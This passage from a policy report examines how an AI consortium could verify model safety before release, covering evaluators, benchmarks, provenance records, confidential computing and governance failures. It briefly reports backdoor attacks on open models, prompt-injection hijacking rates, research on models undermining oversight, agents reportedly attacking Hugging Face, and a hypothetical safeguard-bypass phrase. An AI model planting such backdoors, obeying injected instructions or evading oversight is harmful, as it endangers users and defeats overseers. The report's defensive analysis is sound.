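The cheapest option is to rely on the members' own report. The people who write it know the model best, but they also choose what to leave out. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what the February edition said about AI speeding up AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and vague questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August edition. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

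*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the public version of the August report said AI was not yet making research faster "by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, said the factor was plausibly above two. Outside readers had little chance of noticing this difference. If a supplier had set its condition at two, the public report would have satisfied it.

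A shared test suite makes it harder for developers to present only favorable evidence, because they all face the same questions. AILuminate, which the industry group MLCommons launched in 2024, has over 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the developers saw neither the prompts nor the model that graded the answers. A suite is expensive to build but cheap to reuse. However, it tests only the model's answers, so it cannot show that a member trained on forbidden data.

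An outside auditor can design tests for a particular model, but how much it learns depends on the contract. METR (2026) checked Claude Opus 5.5 in September, running five tasks over 10 working days of access through Anthropic's standard API. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. METR also said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Northgate's clause would therefore have to require Larch to say whether the threshold was met, and forbid the members to edit its answer.

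An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to staff, internal models and training records.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The members themselves | Everything they have | None | Low |
| Shared test suite | The model's answers | High, if outsiders run it with private prompts | High to build, low to repeat |
| Hired auditor | Usually the model and agreed documents | Depends on who chooses, pays and edits | Days or weeks of specialist work |
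| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | Depends on what the host can refuse or redact | Several people for months |

The only detailed figures for the last row come from a METR study of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, that comes to about $160,000 in staff time. An eight-week delay would cost Alder, Birch and Cedar $17 million, so they would save far more by letting the evaluator start during training than by hiring a cheaper one.

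### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September, but their arrangements differ greatly. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were now embedded at the company.

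According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the six independent evaluators have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They normally cannot see customer data, conversations with lawyers or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand the removal of passages in a few categories fixed in advance. If METR considers the cuts excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

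METR's earlier study shows how much such cuts can hide. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that they had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. He also said that the study began before the September promise and is separate from it, so it is at best indirect evidence of how the embedded team will fare.

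OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to saved checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Two of the agreements are public in some detail:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
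|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own training or oversight? | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? |
| Main limits | OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to and can redact confidential information | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and each request for further access |

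Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi also complains, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

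OpenAI's first phase falls short of its promise, while Anthropic's terms, as written, come much closer to it. As of early December, there seem to be no published findings from evaluators embedded under either promise.

Some of OpenAI's terms would defeat Northgate's clause. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include a model awaiting its release test. Transluce's unredacted findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Larch could similarly send Northgate a full confidential report and publish a shorter one. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under a similar rule, an engineer's warning that the members had tested the wrong checkpoint might never reach Northgate.

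Transluce will also report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If Larch did the same, Northgate could treat a refused request as a failure to complete the test.

Access also has to last long enough to be useful. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators got six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

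### Model Risk Bench

A consortium that can't afford an embedded team might use a public set of tests. Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA released on 1 December with Microsoft and other companies, combines definitions of risks, tests for them and ways to reduce them through further training. Its contributors include Cisco, Scale AI and Reflection, a member of the Nemotron Coalition.

NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote the list of risks behind it. This is probably the list the two companies had published by October, which Help Net Security describes as 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The categories suit a business deciding whether to use a model. They are less useful for judging whether publishing the weights would help someone build a weapon, although the content category may cover some of that.

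Infosecurity Magazine reports that the list is already part of a public safety ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. There seem to be no published results for Model Risk Bench as a whole. Scores from Gray Swan, a start-up that developed 12 other benchmarks with NVIDIA, come from a separate tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in that tracker's tests, attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading took control of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A gap that wide shows that a common test can distinguish models clearly enough to be used in a contract.

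No consortium, including the Nemotron Coalition, appears to make release depend on Model Risk Bench. Northgate could write the suite into its clause, but would have to specify the version and choose the pass marks. Because anyone can download the suite, the members could train on it, so Larch would also need private questions of the same kind.

### When no member knows the whole model

A single company can, in principle, trace every step in making its model. In a consortium, one member may supply the data, another may train the base model, and a third may do the post-training, and each may keep its methods secret from the others.

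Suppose Birch removes all papers on making viruses more contagious from its dataset. Alder adds a large collection of web pages to the same training run, including some of those papers. Cedar then trains the model to refuse questions about viruses and tests it, but Alder changes the model again after the test. Birch can truthfully certify its data, Alder its training code and Cedar its test. Northgate would receive three accurate certificates for a model that contains knowledge of how to make viruses more contagious and may no longer refuse to explain it.

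The certificates need to connect to one another, so each member could sign a record with the fingerprints of everything it received and passed on. The dataset Alder used should match the one Birch sent, and the model Cedar tested should match the one the members intend to publish. In this example, Alder's web pages would show up as an input that nobody had certified, and the published file would not match the one Cedar tested. The contract should also make one member, probably the convenor, responsible for the complete record, with the right to inspect the others' work. Neither OpenEuroLLM nor the Nemotron Coalition seems to have published which member, if any, has that job.

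Larch still has to test the finished model, because the model can be dangerous even if its records are correct. It also needs the records, because a test can miss deliberate sabotage. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open Alibaba model, using public data and a rented chip. When the input contained a secret trigger, the model revealed a project's passwords and keys. In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A member would have far more opportunity to do this than an outsider, and Larch's 500 requests would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

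### Checking without revealing secrets

Birch may refuse to show its data to Alder, which competes with it in other markets. Larch does not want the members to see its questions, and the members may not want Larch to have a copy of the weights. Some techniques for getting around these confidentiality problems already work on a small scale.

One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. The members load the weights, Larch loads its questions, and only the score comes out. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on an open Llama model this way. Later that year, the TEE.fail project showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from current enclaves, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.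 Northgate has physical access to its servers, so the members would still have to trust it to some extent.

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that an answer came from the model with a particular fingerprint, without requiring the checker to trust the machine or see the weights. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang demonstrated this with a system called zkLLM, which took under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If each of Larch's 500 answers needed one such proof, proving them all would take about five days on the same hardware, and longer for a much larger model. The proofs would not show how the members had trained the model, and nobody seems to have proved the whole training of a very large model in this way.

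Consortium members can share control of a model by encrypting its weights and splitting the key, for example so that any two of three members can rebuild it. Splitting keys this way is routine, but once two members decrypt the weights, either can keep a copy. Forethought's proposal to divide an international project's weights among its founders would need a way to prevent this, perhaps by decrypting the weights only inside a secure enclave.

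The members could run the model without opening its weights if each held a share that is meaningless on its own and they computed every answer together. In 2023 a system called PUMA did this with a model of 7 billion parameters, but it took about five minutes per token, so an answer of 300 tokens would take about 25 hours. Faster methods have appeared since, but shared computation is still far slower than running the model normally.

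Chips that run a workload only if several parties permit it would be quicker, but they are still mostly a proposal. They would have to resist the kind of physical attack that broke the enclaves, and most chips already in data centres were not designed to do so.

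## How do these arrangements fail, and which safeguards help?

Even if Larch tests the right file with the right questions, the test could protect nobody if a member or supplier gives users the model before the result comes in. Something close to this happened in 2022 between OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and compute. A year later, a job offer from Microsoft helped undo a decision by OpenAI's board. Both cases are only comparisons, because they involve one developer and its supplier rather than a consortium. There seems to be no similarly detailed account of a safety failure inside an AI consortium, and much of what could go wrong in one is still prediction.

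### The test in India

According to Microsoft's 2023 account, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes date from 2021. Before its first release or use in a product, a model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on needed a review to find out what it could do.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Fortune (2023) reported the following February that users there had apparently encountered the misbehaving chatbot months before its public launch. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020.

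In June 2024, the New York Times reported claims about the safety board by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher (Roose, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed that the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft tested it without the board's approval. He said that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

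Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald published the article with his denial. After publication, Shaw corrected himself and said that Bing had run a small trial with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

This correction is the best evidence in the case, because Microsoft had little reason to admit to a bypass that never happened. The claim that the board then ignored the warning signs rests mainly on Kokotajlo's account. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted more caution. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead. In 2023 Lokmat Times carried an agency summary of a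 Wall Street Journal story reporting that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly with GPT-4 in Bing. It is unclear how many people used the early model or whether it seriously harmed any of them.

During the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers also alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, testified that if the allegation was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra.

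Microsoft was able to bypass the board because some of its teams had the model. The obvious safeguard is to enforce approval technically as well as by rule, for instance by encrypting the weights and giving the supplier a key only after the reviewers have signed. The supplier's engineers would then have to wait for the key before they could start fitting the model into a product. In the invented consortium, this restriction needs to apply to Northgate as much as to the members, because Northgate holds the weights during Larch's tests and could run its own trial.

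The contract also has to settle whether a trial counts as a release. Northgate or Alder could easily persuade itself that 500 users in one country don't count. A strict rule would require a review before anyone outside the members' staff uses the model. But small trials reveal faults, as this one apparently did, and requiring a full review of each would mean fewer trials. A two-day review for small trials might be a reasonable compromise. Approval given after a trial has begun should not count, because reviewers would then have to find fault with something their colleagues have already done.

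### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The Indian trial was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The board, which belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, voted 4–0, partly because of a report by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports from the Musk trial that Sutskever had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of creating an environment that did not favour safe development. Another board member, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it.

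Microsoft had no seat on this board, as The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* noted at the time, but it had a licence to OpenAI's technology, had invested $13 billion and had provided custom-built supercomputers. Soon after the dismissal, it offered a job to every OpenAI employee. Nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Sutskever signed it too. Five days after the dismissal, the board voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

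A threat by hundreds of people to resign is fairly weak if each of them has to find a new job. Microsoft gave OpenAI's staff an alternative nearly as good as staying, since they could keep their colleagues and work for a company with the chips and the licence to continue. The board still had the formal authority to keep Altman out, but it might have been left in charge of an almost empty company. Northgate could put pressure on the invented consortium by refusing to supply it, but a supplier that can also hire the whole team has much more power.

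It is harder to say how far Microsoft was responsible for the reversal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied that Microsoft had pressured the board, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. California Insider quotes him as saying he wanted to help the board get control of its employees because he feared they would leave en masse. Investors were already trying to bring Altman back the day after the dismissal, and Altman was discussing a new AI venture, which his staff might have joined. The board also hurt its case by refusing to explain itself. OpenAI's executives threatened to quit unless it gave its reasons or resigned within 30 minutes, and Nadella said he too had asked repeatedly for details and learned little.

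Helen Toner, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that Microsoft played a critical, though indirect, role. Microsoft's offer probably made the staff's threat more believable and sped up a reversal that might have happened anyway. The dispute was also not only about safety. An internal OpenAI memo attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in communication.

The reversal changed who oversaw safety. Two independent board members resigned, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned their replacements lacked the same experience with safety.

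A consortium could ask its suppliers not to recruit members' staff during a dispute and for six months afterwards. This would be awkward to enforce, because competition authorities are suspicious of no-hire agreements between employers, and it would penalise engineers uninvolved in the dispute. A simpler safeguard is for the decision body to write down its reasons before it acts and have them ready to publish, though publication could expose its sources or invite a lawsuit. Neither measure would have stopped OpenAI's staff from following Altman to a new company.

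### NVIDIA's several roles

NVIDIA's role in the Nemotron Coalition raises a concern about conflict of interest. NVIDIA convened the coalition, trains the first shared model on its own cloud, and sells chips and computing services to the industry its members belong to. It also worked with Microsoft to write the list of risks behind the Model Risk Bench tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face, an outside contributor to those tests, for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face would then belong to the company whose models the tests are supposed to measure. There is no evidence that NVIDIA has misused its position.

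There is a good argument that these roles make NVIDIA more careful. A developer that goes bankrupt after releasing a harmful model loses only what it had. NVIDIA sells to most of the industry, so it would suffer if an accident led to strict new laws or frightened its customers away from open models. It thus bears some of the harm that one member's carelessness does to the others. NVIDIA also understands the models and can stop a training run, while an outside committee might be unable to do either.

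The argument against is that NVIDIA earns money whenever somebody trains or runs a model, safe or not, and doesn't bear most of the harm to the public. Suppose, hypothetically, that publishing a month early would earn a chip supplier an extra $30 million, but with a 2% risk of an accident that would cost the supplier $1 billion in lost sales and everyone else $4 billion. The supplier's expected loss is $20 million, less than the extra $30 million, so it publishes early, even though the total expected loss is $100 million. It would wait only if the accident would cost it more than $1.5 billion.

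The members may be reluctant to object because they need NVIDIA's chips for their other work. Without falsifying any results, whoever writes a test can leave out the risks that would be most expensive to fix.

NVIDIA therefore probably has stronger incentives to prevent some risks than others. It has a strong reason to stop business customers from losing their data through a hijacked model, because those customers would blame the product. It has less reason to delay a model that might help a stranger build a weapon.

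NVIDIA's part in the Open Secure AI Alliance raises a similar question about motives. Mark Weatherford, its head of cybersecurity policy, said NVIDIA wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new AI laws, according to Tech.eu. That could lead to better standards, or to standards that make stricter laws look unnecessary. Asked whether members would really share information with rivals, Weatherford accepted that some would ask whether it was best for their own company. The Linux Foundation hosts the alliance and vets applicants, hundreds of whom are waiting. This means NVIDIA doesn't control admission, but it doesn't prevent NVIDIA from writing the tests.

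The usual safeguard is recusal, where anyone with a stake in a decision takes no part in it. This works badly when everyone has a stake. If NVIDIA stepped aside from the decision to release the first model, Mistral, which is building it with NVIDIA, would have to step aside too. An outside panel would have to decide instead, and NVIDIA would have to give the panel the model and wait for its decision.

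*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) borrows a stricter test from NASA, where a team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could kill astronauts. A reviewer of Nemotron models would need the same technical, managerial and financial independence from NVIDIA. Engineers qualified to do this have often worked for an AI company or hope to, so a consortium could probably get a separate budget more easily than independent experts.

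### Failures that are mostly still predictions

| Failure | Seen in an AI consortium? | Safeguard | What the safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members block one another and nothing can pass | No known case | An outside adjudicator decides after a set time | The side that expects to win there stops negotiating |
| A cautious member leaves | No known case that weakened safety | It must finish the agreed tests and hand over its test materials | A harder exit puts off new members |
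| A supplier or rival buys a member | Nearly: NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face | The member's vote lapses until the others accept the buyer | The member is worth less, and the others may turn away a careful buyer |
| The members move to a less demanding supplier | No known case | Several suppliers or funders adopt one standard | An error in the standard affects every project |
| Nobody answers for the joint model | No, but seen between Microsoft and OpenAI | One named person owns each decision | That person may refuse anything that is hard to defend |
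| A safety condition becomes a commercial one | No known case | Published, narrow wording with an expiry date | It misses dangers that nobody foresaw |
| The members publish dangerous weights | Consortia have published weights, with no known disaster | A trial period as a hosted service, then approval by two separate bodies | Hosting bills and delay |

Under DESCA's rules, Cedar could veto a release while Alder vetoed the test that would satisfy Cedar, and no vote could override either of them. The nearest real case is again OpenAI, whose founders realised in 2017 that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever testified that Musk, one of the founders, did not object to a for-profit company as long as he controlled it and held most of the financial stake. The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board early in 2018. A year later OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary that signed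 with Microsoft. Musk's departure ended the deadlock, but the remaining founders came to depend on Microsoft instead.

The consortium member that leaves over safety will usually be the one most worried about it. If Cedar left over a release, Alder and Birch would lose their safety testers and the only vote against them. An exit rule can keep Cedar's test materials in the project, but the project would still lose Cedar's judgement.

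A takeover can change a member's interests without changing the membership list. Hugging Face convened BigScience and helped start BigCode while it was independent. If it convened another consortium after the sale, a chip supplier would own the convenor.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a laboratory to try to avoid stopping if it would lose years of work. It could withdraw from the agreement, reorganise itself or move the work to another country. They want funders, insurers, cloud companies and customers all to require outside supervision, so that the laboratory faces the same requirement whichever of them it deals with. They concede that this would bind only laboratories willing to cooperate, and that a law will be needed for the rest. A common standard adopted by several suppliers also raises competition law issues, though these are less of a problem for a group of charities or public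 funders.

Unclear responsibility is easier to document. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that its image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests. His managers told him to take the problem to OpenAI, because the product used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He did so and, according to AIWI, got no reply. He then published a letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), he asked Microsoft's own board to investigate whether the company's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by demanding that he take the letter down. Each company could say the other was responsible, and in a consortium of eight or more members, each would have more companies to hold responsible instead of itself.

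That conditions drift towards commercial advantage is mostly inferred. Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI gave it no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. A restructuring in 2025 gave Microsoft those rights and removed the cap on its returns. Nadella defended Microsoft's stake by saying the company had taken a large risk. The original exclusion would have kept the most powerful models out of Microsoft's licence, though it was not strictly a safety condition, and it was given up in a commercial negotiation. Microsoft also gained a right to take part in "major decisions" that affect its commercial use of the technology. If Northgate had a similarly broad right over "unsafe" releases, it could raise that right whenever the rent was being discussed.

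For irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the rule used for nuclear weapons, in which two people must each turn a key. This rule helps only if the two people can disagree. If Alder and Birch held the keys, they could release the model as easily as under an ordinary vote.

### A public register of decisions

Most of these failures are easier to prevent, or at least to trace, if someone records who decided what. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers keep a register of important decisions and complete the main part of each entry before acting on the decision. An entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the whole entry, while the public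 would get a summary naming the person responsible. The supervisor would keep the objectors' names confidential, so that a junior engineer could object without being punished for it.

They also set a standard for judging whether such a system is real. The system needs a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative measure. A count of stops is ambiguous, since many stops could mean either watchful supervisors or careless engineers.

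Publishing a register is meant as a first step that a developer can take alone. The next step would be a contract that lets an outsider stop a release, followed by a law. No AI consortium seems to have published such a register.

The supervisor would also record its own decisions not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, a bank that collapsed in 2023 after years of warnings from the Swiss supervisor, which never used its strongest powers. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the Deployment Safety Board made the same mistake when it learned of the Indian trial. A rule requiring the board to write down why it was letting Bing go ahead might have made someone hesitate.

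But a register doesn't help with decisions that nobody records. A team that doesn't regard a small trial as a release won't enter it, so the consortium needs an independent record, such as a log of every copy of the weights that leaves a server. Naming the people responsible can also make them too cautious. Surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients, and a named executive could similarly refuse every unusual model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the process instead of the outcome, which they think reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Detailed entries can also reveal weaknesses that attackers could use, or product release dates to competitors.

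The case for the register rests on analogy. *Who Can Say No?* lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to aircraft black boxes, as illustrations, not as evidence that similar ones would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. The register is still worth trying because it costs little and a developer could drop it if it proved useless.

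One proposal is for an independent body to judge whether developers' answers meet the standard, with a shared fund to which no contributor gives more than 20% of the money. The fund would need at least five contributors, and with exactly five, each would have to give 20%. Alder, Birch, Cedar, Harbour and Northgate could meet that minimum, but if one stopped paying, the other four would have to give 25% each and break the rule. The fund therefore needs at least six contributors to stay within the limit if one leaves.

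### One release dispute, step by step

Suppose the invented consortium has adopted these safeguards and finished training. The contract lets the members have the weights only if the model gives usable help with at most 10 of Larch's 500 dangerous requests. Larch reports that the model helped with 13. Alder and Birch want to publish anyway, but Cedar does not. Alder argues that four of the 13 answers contain nothing that isn't in a school textbook. Excluding them would bring the count to nine.

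On day 0, Northgate begins the hold by keeping the weights on its servers. It published this condition before the members signed. The trigger is a single number, so Northgate doesn't have to decide whether the model is dangerous and cannot ask for anything else. During the hold, only Larch and the members' repair team may run the model, so Northgate may not try it out on its own customers. The repair team starts work without waiting for the dispute to end.

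The members record the dispute in the register and name the head of Alder's training team as the person who wants to release the model. Readers of the public summary can see that somebody has objected.

The members have five days to appeal, and Alder appeals on the fourth. Three adjudicators from a list in the contract will decide within 14 days. One of them advised Birch last year, so she steps aside and a substitute takes her place. The recusal rule covers the people who interpret the test but not the members who vote, because if every member with a product waiting had to step aside, Cedar alone would decide on the release.

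On day 18, the adjudicators rule only on whether the four answers count as usable help under the contract. Larch mixes them with 20 others so that the adjudicators don't know which are in dispute. They decide that two of the four don't count. The total falls to 11, one over the limit, so the hold continues. Alder will find it arbitrary that a single answer decided the matter, but a vaguer limit would have given both sides more to argue about.

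The repair team finishes on day 32, and Larch then runs a second test, which uses 500 new requests and ends on day 46. If the repairs had changed nothing, and the model still gave usable help with 2.2% of such requests (11 in 500), it would have a 46% chance of passing by luck. Northgate would do better to set a lower limit for the second test, since a limit of five would cut that chance to about 4%. In this case, the repaired model gives usable help with three requests and passes.

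**Day 48: the release.** Northgate has two days to hand over the weights. Suppose it now refuses to do so unless the members rent its servers for a year. The published condition contains no such term, so the adjudicators can order the handover and award the members money that Northgate deposited when it signed. Alder and Birch then vote to publish. At the earlier estimate of $17 million for an eight-week delay, the 48 days have cost the three members about $15 million. Most of that paid for the repair and the second test. The appeal added no delay because the repairs continued during it.

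Harbour's last payment depends on the same test. If Alder had looked for a replacement funder on day 18, the other large funders' use of the same standard would have helped, because a funder without one could have paid for the release.

A narrow trigger can miss a serious flaw, which could have happened in this dispute. Suppose that on day 47 an engineer at Birch reports that a hidden phrase makes the model ignore all its safeguards. Larch's requests did not include the phrase, so the model has passed and Northgate has no ground for a hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. Northgate could then keep the weights for seven days on its own authority, and the adjudicators would have to decide within that week whether the report justified a longer hold.

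The contract also has to specify what happens if the adjudicators don't decide in time. If the stop lapses, a slow panel could allow a dangerous model to be published. If it continues, Northgate could delay a competitor by raising one alarm after another. Because publication can't be undone, the better default is probably a single automatic extension of three weeks, with a penalty if Northgate knowingly raises a false alarm.

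If Alder had copied a late checkpoint to its own disks before the test, none of these steps would stop it from publishing that copy on day 1. It could argue with the adjudicators afterwards, and they could only penalize it.
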